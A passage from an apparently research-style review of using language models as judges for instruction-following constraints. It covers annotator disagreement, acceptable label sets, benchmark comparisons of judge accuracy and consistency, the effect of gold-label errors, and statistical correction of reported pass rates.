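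Guerdan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even if annotators make no mistakes, their forced choices determine which labels they find acceptable only when the task is *fully specified*, meaning that each possible set of acceptable labels has its own option. A yes/no question needs only an added "maybe" option that annotators must choose whenever both answers are reasonable. Yes, partial and no can form seven different sets, so a single extra option would show that a constraint has several acceptable labels but not which ones. "Partial" can't serve as the extra option because it already describes how much of the constraint a response meets.

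### Three ways to score one answer

If a judge then labels the letter, a researcher could compare its label with the majority label, the distribution of labels, or the acceptable set. The acceptable set needs a cut-off, and in this table a label is acceptable if at least half of the group would accept it. The distribution score is the share of annotators who chose the judge's label.

| Judge's answer | Majority | Distribution | Acceptable set, divided group | Acceptable set, flexible group |
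|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| partial | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority score penalizes "partial" and "no" equally. The distribution score separates them, but it is the same for both groups, and no single answer can score above 0.6. Only the acceptable set shows that "partial" is a good answer for the flexible group. However, its cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, and lowering it from half to 40% would make "partial" acceptable to the divided group as well.

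A researcher can avoid the cut-off by asking the judge, as well as the annotators, for a set of acceptable labels. Guerdan and colleagues favour a score that squares the difference between the judge's and the annotators' acceptance rates for each label and sums the results, so a lower score is better.

| Labels the judge accepts | Divided group | Flexible group |
|---|---|---|
| yes only | 0.32 | 0.64 |
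| yes and partial | 0.52 | 0.04 |

The judge that accepts only yes does better for the divided group, but the judge that accepts both labels does much better for the flexible group. Someone who collected only forced choices couldn't tell which judge to prefer.

### Choosing the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters when researchers choose among real judges. They used 11 existing rating tasks, such as whether a summary is fluent or a comment is toxic, each with at least three human labels per item. The judges were commercial language models, and each answered repeatedly, both with a forced-choice prompt and with one that asked for every reasonable label.

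The human labels were all forced choices, so the researchers had to simulate what people would have accepted. They used a parameter, β, for the chance that someone who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the letter example, with yes as the positive label, β is 0 for the divided group and 1 for the flexible one. The researchers tried a range of β values for people, based on the values they had measured in the judges.

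They then ranked the judges by each measure of agreement and tested the top-ranked judge on two practical tasks. One was filtering, where a judge should accept and reject the same outputs as people. The other was estimating how many outputs have a given property. An output counts as having the property when enough people would accept the positive label. If the threshold is 70%, the letter counts as friendly for the flexible group but not for the divided one, even though the two groups voted identically.

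Measures based on forced choice often picked a worse judge, and the loss grew with β. Majority-based measures such as kappa did poorly even when β was small. The best measure for comparing label distributions was nearly as good as the acceptable-set score until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. This range is realistic for AI judges, whose β on the fluency task ran from 0.10 to 0.53. Nobody has measured β for the people who labelled these tasks.

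The published paper, which covers nine models, reports that the usual approach selected judges up to 31% worse than those selected by the acceptable-set approach. The earlier version, which tested five models on one toxicity dataset, gave a maximum of 34%. On one task about whether a sentence follows from another, selecting by kappa yielded the best judge for estimating how common a property is. But on the fluency task, selecting by one distribution measure meant choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

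The design somewhat favours the acceptable-set score, because acceptable sets also define the right answer in both practical jobs. Forced choices may work better for a developer who wants to predict which single label people would choose. The simulation also gives everyone on a task the same β, although people probably vary. The results are good evidence that forced choice can mislead, but measuring how often it does would require acceptable sets from real annotators.

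A further simulation with 50 invented judges helps explain the losses. On items with several reasonable labels, forced-choice measures worked about as well as the others when people and judges tended to choose the same label, but badly when they tended to choose different ones. Giving annotators and judges the same rule for borderline cases, as MCJudgeBench does for the label "partial", should therefore reduce the problem, even if the rule is somewhat arbitrary.

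### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, shows how often experts disagree about single criteria. Physicians could label a criterion only as "met" or "not met" by a response. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these labels from 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one response.

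The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Since 77% of the labels were "met", physicians who labelled at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, which puts kappa just under 0.4. In 94% of the cases, only two physicians gave a label, so nearly every disagreement is a tie with no majority label. Dawid and Skene's method would have little to correct, because it adjusts for annotators' habits, and differences in leniency between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in the labels.

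Differences between criteria account for another 15.8% of the variance, and disagreement about particular cases makes up roughly 70% of the remaining 81.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the whole remainder to such disagreement, but their model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between responses on which both physicians agreed. The 70% estimate compares the variance between two physicians on the same case, which is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, with the total variance of 0.18.

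Their direct analysis of disagreement avoids this problem. The criterion the physicians applied explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed significantly. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so replacing a few outliers would have reduced disagreement very little.

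For part of the dataset, physicians had separately decided as a group what kind of uncertainty each conversation contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Open medical questions didn't make physicians disagree more about the labels. Two physicians can agree that a response admits uncertainty properly even if neither knows the answer. Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas call this effect modest because it explains about 3% of the variance, but a single pair of yes/no votes is hard to predict even if you know the exact odds. The increase from 13% to 28% seems large enough to matter. However, they don't report adjusting for the criterion, so some of the increase may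 come from harder criteria on the incomplete conversations.

Some of the disagreement may also come from physicians who would label the same case differently on another day. Nobody labelled the same HealthBench case twice, so we can't tell how often this happens. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time. Checking this for constraint labels takes little extra work, since annotators can relabel some of their earlier items after a few weeks. If people often change their own labels, a 6–4 split between annotators is weaker evidence of two stable readings.

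### What each option costs

A project that expects more than one defensible label has at least five ways to deal with it.

| Option | Extra work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | At least three annotators | Treats a 6–4 split like a unanimous vote |
| Label distribution | Ten or more annotators | Mixes mistakes with reasonable readings |
| Acceptable set | A harder question for some annotators | People may accept several labels to avoid deciding |
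| "Ambiguous" flag | One extra field | Doesn't show which labels are acceptable |
| Rewritten constraint | Relabelling every affected response | May change what the user asked for |

Estimating a label distribution takes many labels per constraint. For MCJudgeBench's 653 constraints, three annotators would produce 1,959 labels and ten would produce 6,530. Even with ten, an observed share of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so the distribution for any single constraint is very rough. Averages over many constraints are more precise. Guerdan and colleagues found in their simulations that one to three labels per item were too few to choose a judge well, whichever measure they used.

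Using two annotators throughout and adding eight more only where they disagree would miss more than half of the constraints on which opinion is split 60 to 40, because two random annotators give the same label to such a constraint 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the two disagreed on 10% of all constraints, this design would take about 1,830 labels, fewer than using three annotators for everything. Adding annotators to a random sample of the constraints where the first two agreed would at least show how many divided constraints the project had missed.

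Acceptable sets may not take much longer to collect. On a short scale, marking two labels can be easier than choosing between them, although longer scales require more thought. Guerdan and colleagues also tested a version that needs less annotation, in which annotators give both a forced choice and an acceptable set for 100 items, and the researcher uses these pairs to estimate acceptable sets for the remaining items. In simulations, this did almost as well as having the full data, but the simulated annotators followed the same simple pattern that the method assumes, so it may do worse with real annotators.

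Flagging a constraint as "ambiguous" takes the least work, but annotators have to do it themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases physicians would dispute, and measured the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on simple features such as text length scored 0.58, and those based on a model of the text's meaning scored 0.485. Software of this kind can't yet find the disputed cases for annotators. Researchers should score flagged constraints separately.

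Rewriting a constraint is the best remedy when its wording is ambiguous. The HealthBench result suggests that missing information causes more disagreement than hard subject matter does. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one label per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three labels per item on an underspecified one. But when a constraint asks for a vague quality such as friendliness, a rewrite can replace what the user asked for, just as a list of visible signs can.

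A benchmark needs some constraints about meaning and tone, even though their labels are less certain. Dropping every constraint that needs judgment would leave it unable to test much besides form, which is already a weakness of IFEval. Zhou and Shbita tested a fake model that answers every IFEval prompt with the same meaningless text, such as "AAA". Because IFEval checks little besides form, the fake model scored 17.55, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model.

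The right option therefore depends on the constraint. A word limit or a banned letter needs one carefully checked label. Ambiguous wording should be rewritten before labelling starts. If it comes from a real user and has to stay, annotators can record a label for each reading. For vague qualities, acceptable sets seem worth the extra effort, with the cut-off fixed in advance. If the flexible group had labelled the letter to the customer, both yes and partial would count as correct, and a judge that answered no would still be wrong.

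## What the labels show about judges, and how label errors carry over

Lee and colleagues tested seven models as judges on MCJudgeBench. Four ran both with and without reasoning (working through the problem before answering), which makes eleven configurations. Each judge assessed all of a response's constraints in one prompt.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 0.828 | 0.637 |
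| GPT-5.2 | on | 0.809 | 0.616 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 0.821 | 0.607 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 0.848 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | on | 0.858 | 0.598 |
| GPT-5.2 | off | 0.775 | 0.592 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 0.822 | 0.585 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 0.836 | 0.569 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | off | 0.853 | 0.529 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 0.855 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | none available | 0.770 | 0.441 |
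| Always answers yes | | 0.850 | 0.306 |

The three configurations that beat the always-yes baseline on accuracy do so by only two to five of 653 constraints, and two of them are near the bottom on macro-F1. One of these, Qwen3.5-4B, may have had an advantage because it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the responses. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour text resembling their own.

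Judges can also be too strict. GPT-5.2 without reasoning got about 147 constraints wrong, and only 98 constraints have a gold label other than yes. It must therefore have marked down at least 49 constraints that the annotators considered met.

Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.051 for all four models tested with and without it. It lowered accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose performance became more even across the labels but which agreed with the annotators less often overall.

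### The weakness on partial

The judges did well on "yes", less well on "no" and worst by far on "partial". Lee and colleagues show the F1 score for each label only in a chart, but the averages allow a rough estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, the best of the eleven configurations, has a macro-F1 of 0.637, so its three F1 scores add up to 1.91. If its score on "yes" is about 0.9, as its accuracy suggests, the other two average about 0.5, and "partial" is below that.

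When the gold label was "partial", most judges answered "yes" more often than "partial". If used to assign rewards, such a judge would give full credit for partly finished work.

Errors in the gold labels could explain some of this result. With only 33 partial labels, the margin of error is about 17 points. This margin covers sampling error but not labeling errors, which especially affect rare labels. If annotators mistakenly marked 2% of the met constraints as partial, about 11 constraints, or a third of the partial labels, would be wrong. A perfect judge would answer yes on those 11 and be marked wrong. At a 3% error rate, about half of the partial labels would be wrong.

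The published agreement can't rule this out, because it probably covers only about three partials. But label errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since judges also miss many outright violations on IF-RewardBench and LIFT, where no partial label is involved. The blind second labelling proposed earlier would settle much of the question.

### Verdicts that change between runs

Lee and colleagues also measured in three ways how often a judge changes its verdict when the correct label stays the same.

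To measure *intrinsic inconsistency*, they ran each judge five times on the same input at temperature 1, which lets the model's output vary. A constraint counts as unstable if any of the five labels differs from the others. A second measure is the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If four labels are "yes" and one is "partial", the constraint is unstable, but only four of the ten pairs disagree.

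For the other two measures, they set the temperature to zero and changed the input. For one, they reordered the constraints, reformatted the list or rearranged the sections of the prompt. For the other, they used the reworded and reorganized responses that annotators had checked. Each score is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's original verdict.

| Judge | Any change in five runs | Pairs of runs that differ | Prompt changed | Response changed |
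|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 2.9% | 1.6% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 14.1% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 5.2% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 6.6% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 14.7% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24.2% | 12.8% | 6.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.4% | 18.1% | 10.5% | 4.5% |

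Lee and colleagues observe that changing the response usually alters fewer verdicts than repeating the run. This is true of ten of the eleven configurations in the first column, but five runs give a verdict several chances to change, while each rewrite gives it only one. The second column is a fairer comparison, and there it is true of only five. The difference in temperature complicates even this comparison.

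Llama also sometimes failed to return its answer in the required format. Counting those failures raises its inconsistency under changed prompts from 10.5% to 27.6%.

A stable judge isn't necessarily accurate, since one that always answers yes is perfectly stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning was the most stable over repeated runs, but six configurations had a higher macro-F1. When changing the prompt or response affected whether a verdict was correct, it corrected an error about as often as it introduced one, and exactly as often for Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning.

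A judge can also give the same verdict in repeated runs but justify it differently. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, ran four judges repeatedly on the output of two simulated human-resources tools. The verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, but for some constraints that required counting, the most common justification appeared in only about 19% of runs. A judge may count 155 words in one run and 162 in the next, and correctly report both times that the text is under 200, but the same judge would be unreliable on a text of 198 words.

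Majority voting over several runs removes some of the random variation in a judge's output, but it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In Wen and colleagues' tests on IF-RewardBench, five votes raised the correlation between the model GLM-4.6's ranking of responses and the human ranking from 0.42 to 0.48. More votes brought no further gain.

### How close judges come to people

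IF-RewardBench is useful here because Wen and colleagues gave people the same test as the AI judges. The table gives F1 on violated constraints for single requests, longer conversations, and requests governed by a system prompt (a developer's standing instruction to the model).

| | Single request | Conversation | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.739 | 0.744 |
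| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.662 | 0.681 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.607 | 0.627 | 0.595 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.481 | 0.495 | 0.513 | 0.496 |

The best judge scores six points below people on average, but only two points below them in conversations. On constraints that responses followed, Gemini-3-Pro scores almost as high as people (0.909 versus 0.923).

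For the "people" in this table, Wen and colleagues gave each sample to new annotators and inspectors, who followed the same procedure that had produced the original labels. One person working alone would probably score lower, and the best judge might then match or beat that score.

People scored only 0.744. A second team with the same rules and safeguards often disagreed with the gold labels about violations. Some of those disagreements must be the second team's mistakes, since the gold labels went through a further round of checking. Others probably come from wrong gold labels or constraints with two defensible answers. Nobody has separated these causes, so 0.744 isn't necessarily the highest score a judge could reach.

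Wen and colleagues don't say whether the human team used the programs that supplied the gold labels for some instructions. If it did, its verdicts on those instructions would automatically match the gold labels, making people look more accurate than they are. If the team counted by hand, some of its errors are miscounts.

The comparison may also understate what the judges can do, because each had to assess the whole list of constraints in one pass.

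### One constraint per call

Pan and colleagues tested how much that format matters by having two judges assess part of RubricEval in four ways. The judges checked either the whole list in one call or each constraint in a separate call, with or without writing reasons before the verdict. The scores are balanced accuracy.

| Format | Reasons first | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | no | 61.0% | 63.4% |
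| Whole list | yes | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One constraint | no | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One constraint | yes | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Separate calls added between 7 and 12 points, and asking for reasons added between 7 and 9.

However, the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark favours separate calls. They selected constraints on which four judges, including GPT-4.1, disagreed when given whole lists. They then labelled the Easy subset with the answers these judges agreed on in separate calls with reasons. GPT-4.1's score of 96% on Easy items in that format is therefore nearly guaranteed. The Hard subset does not have this particular bias, and there separate calls with reasons raised GPT-4.1's score by only four points.

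Qwen2.5-32B had no part in the labelling and still gained about 7.5 points with reasons. The selection of constraints that confuse judges in the whole-list format may have hurt it too, but Huynh and colleagues, using experts' labels on InFoBench, found a large benefit from separate questions. The direction of the effect seems well supported, but its size is uncertain and depends on the instruction. For system prompts, each judge gained less than two points from separate calls with reasons.

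Pan and colleagues then had GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.1 score the same set of responses to CFBench instructions. When the judges assessed the whole list of constraints in one call and gave no reasons, the share of constraints they marked as met ranged from 55% to 80%, depending on the judge. When they assessed each constraint in a separate call and gave reasons, the share ranged from 62% to 74%. On MCJudgeBench, this improvement would require 653 calls instead of 141.

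### Results for newer judges

Lee and colleagues tested no judges newer than GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The limited evidence on newer judges suggests that they haven't fully solved the problem.

*ComplexIF*, a benchmark from November 2026, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B judge the same responses from 14 models. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 marked 68.1% of the tasks as passed, GPT-OSS 120B 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. GPT-5.5 was the strictest judge for 13 of the 14 models. The 6.9-point gap between the most lenient and strictest judges is much larger than the 1.8-point gap between the scores of the tested models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

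All three judges assessed a task's whole list in one call, so assessing each item in a separate call might narrow the gap. These averages also compare the judges only with each other. GPT-5.5 may be finding violations that the others miss or reporting violations that aren't there, and only labels from outside the panel can show which.

One newer judge has been tested this way. Gemma-4-31B, which Goldstein and colleagues chose for LIFT in October 2026, missed more than half of the violations even when it saw only the relevant passage. It is a fairly small model, and the largest models may well do better.

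### What wrong gold labels do to a judge's score

Every score against gold labels includes the errors in those labels. Suppose the labels are yes or no and 5% of them are wrong at random. A judge that is truly correct on 95% of the constraints matches a gold label when both are right or when both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The judge appears 90.5% correct, and a perfect judge would appear 95% correct. Random label errors also shrink the difference between two judges by a tenth, but the better judge still scores higher on average.

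The effect on rare labels is much larger. If 5% of MCJudgeBench's labels were wrong in this way, and "partial" and "no" both counted as failures, about 28 of the 555 met constraints would be labeled as failures. About 93 of the 98 real failures would keep their failure labels. The set would then have 121 failure labels, 23% of them wrong, so a perfect judge would seem to find only 77% of the failures.

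Errors that annotators and a judge share have the opposite effect. Let e be the share of wrong gold labels, j the judge's true error rate, and s the share of constraints on which both are wrong. With two labels,

apparent accuracy = 1 − e − j + 2s

The judge's true accuracy is 1 − j, so its score is too high whenever 2s is greater than e, that is, when the judge repeats more than half of the annotators' mistakes. The table shows this for a judge with 95% true accuracy and gold labels with a 5% error rate.

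| Share of the wrong gold labels that the judge repeats | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 90.5% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

This is why, in the earlier example, a judge that shared a lenient annotator's mistakes outscored one that made none.

Labels and judges can share mistakes because a badly worded constraint misleads both people and models, and both can easily miss a violation in the middle of a long response. Shared mistakes are more likely when annotators have seen a model's suggestion, or when models supply the labels, as in RubricEval. People agreed with RubricEval's labels on only 85% of a sample. If all the disagreements were label errors, a judge that made none of those errors would score about 85%, while one that repeated some of them could score higher. Collecting more labels in the same way would make the estimate of a judge's accuracy more precise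 but would not remove this bias.

### Correcting a pass rate

Developers mostly use a judge to estimate how often a model meets its constraints. The judge's errors distort that estimate, but developers can correct it with simple algebra if they know how often the judge makes each kind of error.

The correction needs two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of met constraints that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of violated constraints that it rejects. These are the judge's recall on yes and on no. If θ is the true pass rate, the reported pass rate p combines the met constraints that the judge accepts with the violations that it misses:

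p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues, a different group from the MCJudgeBench team, apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

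Take Gemma's figures from LIFT. Its sensitivity is 221/227, or 0.974, and its specificity is 33/78, or 0.423. If it reports that a model met 90% of its constraints, then

θ = (0.90 + 0.423 − 1) ÷ (0.974 + 0.423 − 1) = 0.323 ÷ 0.397 = 0.81

Out of 100 constraints, the model met about 81 and violated 19. Gemma correctly marked 79 of the 81 as met but also marked 11 of the 19 violated constraints as met, which adds up to the 90 it reported.

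| Reported pass rate | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|
| 95% | 94% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 70% | 31% |

The correction is small when the pass rate is high because there are few violations to miss. Above a true pass rate of about 96%, Gemma's reported rate would be slightly too low. At lower pass rates, each point of difference in the reported rate corresponds to about 2.5 points in the true rate. A model that violated every constraint would still get a reported pass rate of 58%.

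The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose answers are unrelated to whether the constraint was met. For example, a judge that always answers yes has a J of 0. The formula then divides by zero, which is appropriate because the judge's answers contain no information.

### How precise the corrected figure is

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for this. Its main ingredient is the variance

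[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] ÷ J²

where n is the number of constraints the judge assessed for the new pass rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of violated and met constraints with human labels. A larger n shrinks only the first term, so, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, more judge calls can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the human labels. With LIFT's 78 and 227 labels, the 95% interval around the 81% runs from about 75% to 89%, even if the judge assesses an unlimited number of constraints. With 1,000 constraints, it runs from about 73% to 90%.

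That is a disappointing result for 305 human labels. If people had labelled a random sample of 305 constraints from the new model's responses, they could have estimated a pass rate of 81% to within 4.4 points either way, without any judge. Using the judge adds so much uncertainty here because it requires dividing the variance by J², which multiplies the variance by more than six when J is 0.4.

The method is worthwhile with better judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. The judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, giving a J of 0.84. It then labelled 65,704 pairs, far more than people could have.

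Developers can also add information from outside the sample. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* combines human labels and judge verdicts with known limits on the judge's error rates, and reports more accurate estimates than existing methods produce.

### When the correction goes wrong

The formula requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the new setting as in the labelled sample. The mix of met and violated constraints may differ, because the formula handles each group separately. But violations must be about as hard to spot as in the sample, and compliant responses about as easy to recognise.

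This assumption may not hold for LIFT's sample. Goldstein and colleagues chose set numbers of items by type of constraint and by the verdict of an earlier judge, Qwen2.5-32B. Selecting by a judge's verdict can bias the correction, even though including extra violations would not, because it changes which violations are in the sample. Qwen rejected 145 of the 305 items. If it rejects a smaller share of LIFT's constraints in normal use, the sample contains too many violations that Qwen could catch, and those are probably easier for Gemma as well. Gemma's real specificity would then be below 0.42, and the corrected pass rate below 81%. Weighting each group by its normal share would fix this. Without that weighting, the 81% is best read as a worked example, not an estimate for LIFT.

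Error rates from artificial responses can be even more misleading. GPT-oss-120B accepted 88.3% of *SEQUOR*'s answers written to comply and rejected 98.8% of those written to violate. With these rates, the formula would correct a reported pass rate of 90% to 102%, which a developer would know is impossible. It would correct a reported 80% to a believable 90%, which could be just as wrong but harder to notice.

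Comparisons between models are even less reliable. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured J separately for two models' answers to questions from an exam benchmark. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, J in mathematics was similar for Gemma 3 12B (0.64) and Qwen 2.5 7B (0.67), but in biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. A second judge, Mistral Large, showed the same pattern, so the difference wasn't only due to Gemma 4 judging a model from its own family. In one of the two subjects, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

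The same thing could easily happen with constraints. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 81%, but the second makes subtler mistakes, so Gemma catches 32% of its violations instead of 42%. The second model's reported pass rate is then just under two points higher than the first's. Correcting both rates with Gemma's error rates on the first model widens the gap to almost five points, although the models are equally good. Wen and colleagues found that judges do worse on responses from stronger models, so the error would tend to favour the stronger model.

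Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference in J and the uncertainty of that difference. This requires some human labels for every model compared, which reduces the savings that made the judge attractive.

The correction also assumes the human labels are correct. Suppose 10 of the 78 constraints that LIFT's annotators labelled as violated were actually met, and Gemma accepted all 10. Gemma's specificity would then be 33/68, or 0.485, and the corrected pass rate would rise from 81% to 84%. If the labels include "partial", the calculation needs the judge's full three-by-three table of errors. For MCJudgeBench, one row of that table would be estimated from only 33 constraints.
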